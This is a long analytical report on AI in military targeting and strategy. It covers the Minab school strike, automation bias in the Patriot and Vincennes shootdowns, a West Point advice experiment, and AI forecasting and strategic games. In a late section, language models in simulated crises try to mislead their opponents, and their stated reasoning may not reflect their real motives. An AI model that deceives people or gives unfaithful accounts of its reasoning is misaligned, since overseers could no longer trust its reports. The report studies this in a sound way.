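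If the backlog of entries awaiting re-verification grew sharply after the 2025 staffing cuts, that would be evidence that the cuts were partly to blame. If it was already years long in 2024, that would suggest an older problem. Maven's logs could also help by showing where the nomination came from, how long the approver had the file open, and whether staff dismissed alerts one at a time or in bulk.

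The official inquiry has moved slowly. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported that the military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, but that leaders had held off on ordering the third, in which analysts review all relevant imagery and intelligence. Those analysts typically come from the DIA. Because the DIA's label was wrong, an outside reviewer would be more credible. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings.

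### Mistake, negligence or crime

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had committed war crimes, but some lawyers found its reasoning too thin. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Opinio Juris published a piece with a blunter title, *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026).

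The disagreement is mostly about intent. Just Security argues that the strike probably broke the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which is easier to establish than a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent, and an outdated database entry falls well short of that. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* replies that a failure to verify can be so gross that it becomes evidence of intent, or of consciously accepting the risk. The debate continued in November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) re-examined the evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

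According to Just Security, American military law offers a more realistic route because it punishes negligent dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to tie the failure to a particular person, which is hard if one office left the label unchanged, another never received the note and a third relied on both. The officer who approved the strike is the easiest person to name but may have had the least chance to find the error. Völkerrechtsblog therefore proposes extending the duty to verify to the software itself, which would also require a force using AI to take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable.

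### Using AI to slow a strike down

CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, an article on the small news site The Yeshiva World. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to cross-check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

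Automated comparison of satellite images can be used to stop or delay a strike. It existed before the war, but Albergotti's sources described it as something reviewers requested after noticing an anomaly, and a building that seems normal would not prompt a request. Running the comparison on every target would remove that weakness.

A rough calculation suggests that this could be practical. Suppose that ten of 13,000 targets are wrongly labelled, and that software flags nine of them along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. People would then have about 660 targets to examine. At an hour each, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts would finish in under three days, compared with 54 days for all 13,000.

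The software could be useful even if it were less accurate than a human analyst, as long as it checked things that people would otherwise skip. It would do harm if people stopped checking because they assumed the software had done it. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven was roughly 60 per cent accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84 per cent for people. Those figures are old, and finding a school on a map is a different task from recognising a vehicle in a drone video.

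The best reason for caution is that staff reportedly ignored alerts before the Minab strike. Staff in a busy headquarters would probably ignore another alert too. A check is more likely to work if it blocks the strike until a named person has recorded why the target is still valid. However, commanders would need a way to bypass the check for urgent targets, and they might come to use it routinely.

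Leaders also influence whether people take such checks seriously. On 2 March, two days after the strike, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". On 26 May Cooper sent his forces a memo telling them to "exercise judgment before you employ your weapons" (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). His spokesman called the memo a general reminder.

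### Maven in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common. Shabibi (2026) examines a longer record in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with Maven's introduction and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

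The second finding is the safer one. It challenges the claim that better detection spares civilians, and anyone making that claim should have evidence for it. The increase in deaths is much harder to attribute to Maven. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. The number of strikes also rose steeply, from 48 in President Obama's eight years, or six a year, to 63 in 2019 alone, according to figures in Common Dreams. With about ten times as many strikes, deaths could have risen tenfold even if each strike was no more dangerous than before.

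Dividing deaths by strikes would help, but it could hide part of Maven's effect, because software that finds more targets may cause some of the extra strikes. Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and without that detection the attack might never have happened.

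The data are also poor. Airwars estimates that US forces have killed between 92 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007. As of early 2020, the US military had admitted to killing two, a woman and a child who died in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified. With that information, researchers could compare strikes with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules. This would be far more informative than comparing the years before and after 2017.

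### Approving a strike and judging it

A military investigation of that April 2018 strike, published by The Intercept (2023), acknowledged the deaths of the woman and child but found that the forces had followed standard procedures. Both findings can be true, because a strike can pass every required step even if nobody has correctly identified who would be hit.

To approve a strike is only to permit it, and an authorised officer can do that in seconds from the target's label. Judging a strike means working out whether the target matches its description in the file and whether destroying it is worth the likely harm. For that, the officer needs evidence that does not come from the label, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse without being treated as an obstacle. At Minab, that evidence could have been a dated photograph, a map search or the analyst's note.

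Armed forces could measure how much judgement officers use when they approve targets. Before a campaign, trainers could run an exercise at the pace of the war's first day and plant among the real targets some files on schools and clinics with plausible but outdated military labels. If officers approved nearly all the planted files, a rule requiring their approval would offer civilians very little protection.

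## Do people still use their own judgement when a machine advises them?

People often keep to their own judgement when a machine's advice conflicts with it, at least if they can check the advice. In an experiment published in 2026, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point seldom followed an algorithm when it was wrong. Crews in combat have done worse, in opposite ways. In 2003 Patriot missile crews trusted software that had misclassified allied aircraft as missiles. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they believed was diving towards them, although their own system showed it climbing.

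The Patriot crews showed automation bias. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would be wiser. Some researchers cite the Vincennes as an example, but the official inquiry does not support this reading.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the software had classed the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against these aircraft.

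Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode (Hawley, CNAS, 2017). The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that crews operated it largely automatically and had learned in training to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq involved only nine missile engagements amid 41,000 coalition flights. If software mistook just one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false targets over that many flights. Nearly one in five of the "missiles" it reported would then be friendly aircraft, even though a crew might work with it for weeks without seeing an error.

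The crews' trust had built up over years. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the fault and that training did not cover it. Patriot's culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's own inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills", and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators, who acted largely as they had been trained to.

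Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because a crew that doubted the software had little else to consult. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic signals friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had worked very poorly, and that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars.

### The Vincennes in 1988

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the Vincennes while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it. Some 290 people were on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, with what the crew reported:

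| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 12,950 feet when the ship fired | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only a Mode III code, which any aircraft can send | Also a Mode II code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | Aegis could not determine this | F-14 |

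The Mode II code appeared on a separate indicator, which reads signals from an area the operator selects. The operator left it set on the airport while the airliner flew on, so it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He reported a possible F-14. A colleague later began reporting that the airliner was descending, although the readout at his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone already sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

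The display layout made the error harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so it appeared only as text on individual consoles. The officer advising the captain on air threats had one of these readouts in front of him but did not check it. He told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

Before the shootdown, Aegis supplied measurements but could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and the crew believed each other's spoken reports instead of checking them against the data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the shootdown as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner. The inquiry contradicts this account, because Aegis made no such identification.

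Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because even without that report the aircraft would have been an unidentified contact flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. All three were judging their own forces, so the tapes are better evidence than their opinions about blame.

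The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, noted the aircraft at 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew thought it was a regular airline flight. The Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so its crew were under much less pressure when they read similar data.

### The experiment with West Point cadets

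Shootdowns are cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often people misuse a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues measured this in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants had to tell from an aircraft's wing taper, wing tip shape and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and they could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

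| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Adviser an algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Adviser a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers at little more than half the public's rate. They paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public barely did. Both groups responded to an algorithm in much the same way as to a person. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, without explaining why they are higher, but the gap between the groups is similar.

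Kahn and colleagues then looked at the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Across all these trials, including those where the algorithm's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, according to the researchers' statistical model.

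Some of the public's switching may have been sensible, since someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Members of the public got 52 per cent of the practice identifications right, barely better than guessing between two answers, while cadets got 77 per cent right. But the gap between the two groups in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

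The figures for rejecting good advice are much less reliable, and they show little about how often people do it. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people were far more likely to dismiss good advice than to follow bad. However, the analysis covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave cadets any advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. The advice was right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the researchers count 229 of those as rejections. Given the cadets' practice scores, they had probably been right from the start in most of the 229 and had nothing to change.

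The study has other limits. Cadets are not serving officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. AI also became much more familiar in the three years between the samples, although Kahn and colleagues point out that recognising a wing shape takes no knowledge of technology. The design could not test errors of omission, in which someone misses a threat because the machine gave no alert.

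West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, which may explain why they did better, but people who choose military careers may also differ from the public. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less convinced that it is more accurate than people.

The 702 members of the public came from a study of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. Kahn and colleagues say that study found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, a little knowledge of AI can lead people to trust it too much, and more knowledge corrects that. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The cadets' results fit the pattern but add little independent support, because the comparison between cadets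 and the public reuses some of the 2024 study's data. In that comparison, people's background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

Other research has found much more deference. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites work in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. Such a wide spread suggests that the rate of automation bias depends heavily on the task and on what else people can see. Reliable software can also make the bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

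It probably also matters whether people form their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiment answered first, but an officer using targeting software often sees its label first and has no earlier answer to defend. The experiment may therefore understate automation bias in a headquarters.

### Plans that anchor a team

In the Army War College game of July 2025, the players asked GPT-4o for a plan as soon as the organisers let them. After they found that the plan ignored resource limits, one player still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan had anchored the team, meaning that the players stayed fixed on the first idea they saw. The team was slow to change course and nearly lost the game as a result.

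People deferred less in another exercise that month, in which army strategists prepared a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. However, they left out Taiwan, and the software did not prompt them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf see the software's omission as a failure of machine reasoning, but the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the strategists had missed it too.

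These are anecdotes about an older model. A better model would produce fewer flawed plans, but it might anchor a team more firmly because players would seldom see it fail. A confident colleague can also anchor a team, so to separate the two effects, organisers could give many teams the same flawed plan and tell half of them that an officer wrote it.

### Losing judgement or never forming it

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's deeper worry is that the next generation of officers will not learn to think without software, even if those who defer to it today might still be able to. They start from what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Officers develop this ability by making decisions under uncertainty, so if they routinely accept a machine's answer, they miss the practice that would teach them to question it.

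This argument is theoretical, but it agrees with Kahneman and Klein's finding that skilled intuition takes long practice with clear feedback. Suppose a junior officer once assessed 40 possible targets a week, and software now settles 35 of them. The officer gets an eighth of the practice, and the five remaining cases are probably the hardest, so a beginner will struggle to learn from them.

Patriot offers some evidence that military skills can fade. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The briefing attributed this to the focus of their training, though, so it does not show that using automation caused the loss.

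Practice lost to automation is easier to replace in tactics than in strategy. An air-defence crew can practise in a simulator with the software's advice switched off. Planners learn partly by drafting options and hearing a general criticise them, and if a language model writes the drafts, they may learn only how to edit. They could also use the model to argue the enemy's side or criticise their reasoning, provided they had done some reasoning first.

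Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers write down the reasons for their decisions, practise challenging recommendations and keep a way of working without AI. An academy could find out whether this helps by testing officers every year with the software turned off and comparing those who followed the programme with those who did not.

### The chocolate factory

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the Army War College, are more pessimistic in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. They argue that combining people and machines won't necessarily give better results, even if each has abilities the other lacks, because people cannot keep up with a system that runs at machine speed.

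Their title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. The belt speeds up, and they hide the chocolates they cannot wrap in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to hide the problem in similar ways:

- They may bundle decisions. An officer who approves 60 targets in three packages of 20, spending ten minutes on each package, has 30 seconds per target.
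- They may accept recommendations without following the procedure for checking them.
- They may change the software's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more decisions itself or show them less information.

An officer would still formally approve every strike, so superiors might see only that the queue was moving.

As evidence of deference, Hill and Gerras cite an Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target suggested by the Lavender system and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". But Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, say that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Staff reportedly ignored alerts before the Minab strike, which may be a better example of people taking less care in order to keep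 up.

The argument is strongest when the enemy controls the pace, as when a crew faces 50 incoming missiles. A force attacking targets of its own choice can usually slow down. If it doesn't, that is a decision by its leaders rather than a limit of the human mind.

Hill and Gerras think AI systems that can kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They suggest that a machine designed to be sensitive to human risks might make more compassionate choices than a person using a machine designed only to advise. But evidence that people supervise machines badly does not show that the machines would do well alone. Patriot's software had already misclassified the Tornado, so removing the crew would not have saved the aircraft.

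### Training, displays and independent checks

After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley recommended more expert crews and a system in which soldiers, not software, make the final decision to fire. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, and for exercises with "unbriefed surprises" so that crews would face situations where the usual response was wrong. Wilcox and Metcalf suggest that planners should see a model fail in training before they use it for real, and should think about a problem themselves before asking the software.

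The cadet experiment suggests that such training could work but does not prove it. To test it directly, researchers would train some crews on the software's known errors, give the others the same hours of ordinary drill, and then show both groups a mixture of right and wrong classifications. They should count correct advice that crews reject as well as wrong advice that they follow, because training crews to distrust all advice would replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

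Better displays can also help people use their own judgement. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended letting crews show altitude on the large screens and looking for a way to keep the identification indicator on the aircraft the operator had selected. Admiral Crowe wanted the display to separate crucial information from the rest. A word such as "ascending" beside the aircraft would have let the captain check what his crew was telling him without looking away from the main display.

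Explaining a machine's recommendation is less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

An independent check needs a separate source of information. Three others on the Vincennes supported the report that the airliner was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. The captain had also moved his most trusted air-defence officer into a new role for operations in the Gulf and put a less experienced officer in the old post. General Crist thought this had removed a double check on reports from the ship's air-defence team.

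All these measures take time, and crews may have very little. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missile and aircraft attacks at the same time. A Patriot crew would then need automatic fire against the missiles, but also time to check the software's identification of aircraft. The Board also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. If these were set before an attack, a crew with only seconds to decide would still have a reason to doubt any "missile" that appeared in one.

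## Are people better than AI at strategic reasoning?

People no longer have a clear lead over AI at forecasting world events, the part of strategic reasoning that researchers find easiest to score. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems scored almost the same. We know much less about whether AI can choose a good course of action against an enemy who reacts, because hardly anyone has given AI and experienced strategists the same problem and scored the results. Even a very good score on such a test would not settle who should decide a war's aims.

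### Does strategy need a creativity that machines lack?

In 2021 the case against strategic AI relied largely on the claim that machines lack creativity. In a review of Payne's *I, Warbot* for War on the Rocks, Salisbury argued that machines search for the best move within the rules people give them, but cannot change those rules. One of her examples was a chess program, which is useless at Go.

Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 is an example of changing the rules in war. President Anwar Sadat meant to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the far bank and restart stalled negotiations. He did not expect to defeat Israel outright. Software built to maximise captured territory would have rated that plan poorly.

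Salisbury seemed to be describing a limit on machines in principle, since she wrote that they "could never adapt" to tasks other than their own, but her evidence came from the systems of her day. Payne's (2016) argument, in *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, was about timing. Payne asked whether machines would be good strategists and answered "yes, but not yet, or any time soon".

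The evidence has gone out of date quickly. By 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess, shogi and Go with a single method, although it had to train separately for each. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires them to break up a problem and change their plan when a step fails. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that they had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 21 November 2026). Nobody could find such a proof by trying every possible argument, because there are far too many.

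AI systems can now solve important open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence against the view that they can only search by brute force or copy what people have already done. It is weaker evidence that they have Sadat's kind of creativity. A person worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and news of a separate proof, found without AI, came on the same day. Mathematics also has fixed rules of logic, and anyone with enough skill can check a proof line by line, whereas Sadat's advisers had no such way to check his plan.

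This difference could limit how useful machine creativity is in war. According to a 2025 article in War on the Rocks, the more original an AI's strategy is, the harder it is for a commander to understand why it should work. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first suspected a mistake. They could wait for the end of the game to find out, but a general who receives an equally strange plan has to decide whether to risk an army on it before seeing whether it works.

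### Can machines find the best explanation?

Hunter and Bowen argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that command at every level needs abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation, while machine learning can only do induction from past cases.

The weeks before Sadat's attack illustrate the difference between induction and abduction. Egypt had often held exercises near the canal without going to war, so by induction, the latest build-up was probably another exercise. Abduction required asking what best explained all the signs together, including the sudden departure of Soviet families from Egypt. Israeli military intelligence analysts were capable of abduction, but they wrongly explained the build-up as an exercise until the morning of the attack.

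Hunter and Bowen mean this as an argument in principle, because they say more data or computing power will not solve the problem. But they aim it at "narrow" AI and treat general AI as science fiction. A critic can therefore accept that a 2023 image classifier doesn't reason abductively and still ask whether a 2026 language model does.

How a system learned doesn't determine how it can reason. Natural selection works by trial and error, yet it produced people who can explain things. A language model learns statistical patterns from text, but that text includes diagnoses, detective work and scientific arguments, and the model may learn to reason in similar ways. Finding a fault in unfamiliar software requires a kind of abduction, because the agent sees a symptom, thinks of possible causes and tests the most likely one. AI agents now do this routinely, but they can usually rerun the program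 within minutes, which a commander cannot do with an enemy's decision.

Abduction still seems to be a weakness for AI. In the MA-Bench test, models were much worse at inferring judgements than at finding stated facts, though the same might be true of people.

Hunter and Bowen regard undecidability as an even bigger obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite a 2019 proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering contains undecidable positions, and war is far less orderly than a card game. But undecidability rules out only a method that is always right. Human generals aren't always right either, so a machine could outperform them without being perfect.

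If Hunter and Bowen are right, the usual division between tactics and strategy is in the wrong place. A ship's gun can be used without knowing why an object is approaching, because people have already decided which objects it may shoot. The captain of the Vincennes needed an explanation and had only minutes to find one. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen went further in a 2022 article on command, arguing that AI cannot reliably complement human judgement of the strategic environment, let alone replace it. His claim is hard to reconcile with the forecasting results since then.

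### Forecasting contests

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in expert forecasts in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue.

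In Tetlock's later tournaments, however, a small minority of volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, predicted world events well year after year. Researchers now compare AI with these and other top forecasters, who are much harder to match than ordinary officials. Friedman found that security officials were badly overconfident, so a government that relies on them could benefit from AI even if it forecasts less accurately than a superforecaster.

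ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this had probably already happened.

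Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's research and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Those scores have not been updated since, although the AI systems have kept improving.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem by having people and AI answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the AI team against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

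| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 is too small to show that the professionals were better. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI. The choice of AI systems also matters, because their score fell to −12.08 when Metaculus combined all 274.

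In a separate open contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an AI took first place for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the subject.

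Some of AI's apparent forecasting skill may come from copying market prices. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction market price, which already combines many people's opinions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters, both human and AI, and found that none reliably beat the price they had been given, after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would look successful by luck at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The superforecasters' combined forecast did not reliably beat the price either. A war cabinet discussing a secret operation has no market price to copy, so AI might do worse there than its scores suggest.

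These contests also cover much more than war. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. The professionals answered only 99 of the 297 questions that season. A separate score for wars, coups and ceasefires would be better evidence about strategic reasoning, provided it covered enough questions to be reliable.

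### From "what will happen" to "what if we do this"

Strategists need to know how their own actions would change events. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but thinks it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, which are about what would follow if something else happened first.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score. Suppose an adviser gives a 30 per cent chance of peace talks if the navy blockades a port and 20 per cent if it doesn't. The government orders the blockade, and no talks follow. Nobody can know whether talks would have happened without it. Past cases can mislead too, because governments often impose blockades when talks are already failing. A system trained on those cases might wrongly predict that a blockade would make talks less likely.

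*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), which introduces a special issue of the business journal *Strategy Science*, sorts strategic questions into four levels:

1. What will happen if present trends continue?
2. What will happen if we do something whose effects we can estimate from past cases?
3. What would happen if we tried something that has worked in other settings?
4. What new understanding of the situation would make the result we want possible?

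The forecasting contests mostly test the first level. Sadat's plan belongs to the fourth, because he changed what the war was meant to achieve. According to the essay, AI is particularly strong at the first level and can help at the others, where people still frame the problem and commit to a choice.

Two studies in the same issue are consistent with this. In one, machine-learning models outperformed human decision-makers at predicting how stock markets would react to company acquisitions. In the other, people who worked on strategic problems with a language model's help considered a wider range of factors but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve. Both studies concern business, where firms face competitors but not military attack.

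Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar whose views the essay summarises, thinks AI cannot do strategy at all, because it recombines patterns from the past while strategists imagine futures without precedent. The new mathematics makes the strong form of that claim hard to defend. The essay leaves open whether a machine has to reason about causes as people do. Speech recognition, for example, improved after engineers stopped building in linguists' theories and let programs learn from results. That worked because they had huge numbers of recordings and knew what the speakers had said. Strategists have far fewer cases and no agreed right answer for each.

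Military tests don't yet show whether people are better than AI at strategic reasoning. The Air Force's DASH 3 experiment compared software with human crews, but on short, well-defined problems. MA-Bench scored analyses of whole crises but didn't include a human comparison. Nobody appears to have published a test in which current models and experienced staffs plan the same campaign and judges score the plans without knowing who wrote them. A persuasive document may describe a bad plan, so the organisers of such a test could also play each plan against the same live opponents.

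### Opponents who bargain and deceive

In war, unlike in a forecasting test, an opponent can look for a machine's weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that was far stronger than any person in ordinary play. He exploited a weakness that researchers had found with another program. An AI strategist that is right on average could have a similar weakness, and an enemy would need to find it only once.

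The board game Diplomacy is a better test of this kind of contest than Go. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate and make promises in private, then all reveal their moves at once, so success depends on judging whom to trust.

By 2021, a program that learned entirely by playing against itself was better than people at a two-player version of Diplomacy without negotiation. In the full seven-player game, still without negotiation, it did badly when playing with programs that had learned from human games, because it had developed habits that worked only with copies of itself.

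In 2022 Meta's Cicero combined a planning engine with a language model that could negotiate. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the average human score and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Payne noted in Engelsberg Ideas that its opponents apparently didn't realise it was a machine.

Cicero seems to have won mainly by planning good moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. This partly supports the older view that machines are better at calculation than at dealing with people. However, Cicero's language model was tiny by today's standards, so its failures are weak evidence about current systems.

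In the more recent *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played opposing national leaders in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, they assessed the opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes tried to mislead them. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent was probably watching for hesitation and "interpreting restraint as weakness".

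That is hard to reconcile with Payne's 2021 statement that AI makes no attempt to understand other minds. But no people took part, so a model's victories show only that it beat other models. A model's written explanation may also not give the real reason for its choice. Payne asked for predictions before actions partly to examine this, and researchers can at least check a prediction against what the opponent did.

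### The KGB's computer model

VRYAN, the KGB's model for warning of an American nuclear attack, shows what can go wrong when people give a slow strategic question to a machine. According to a 1990 review for the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, the program reportedly set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of that. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously weak at 40. By 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45.

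The single number looked objective, but it depended on choices people had made beforehand. The KGB assumed the United States would become more likely to attack as the Soviet Union fell further behind. It also gave each of the 40,000 measures a weight, reportedly based on what Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

A simplified example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose Soviet military strength is 80 per cent of the American level and economic strength is 40 per cent. If the two count equally, the score is 60, which the KGB considered safe. If the economy counts three times as much, the score falls to 50, even though nothing has changed in either country. The KGB could not learn from experience which weights were right, because the United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

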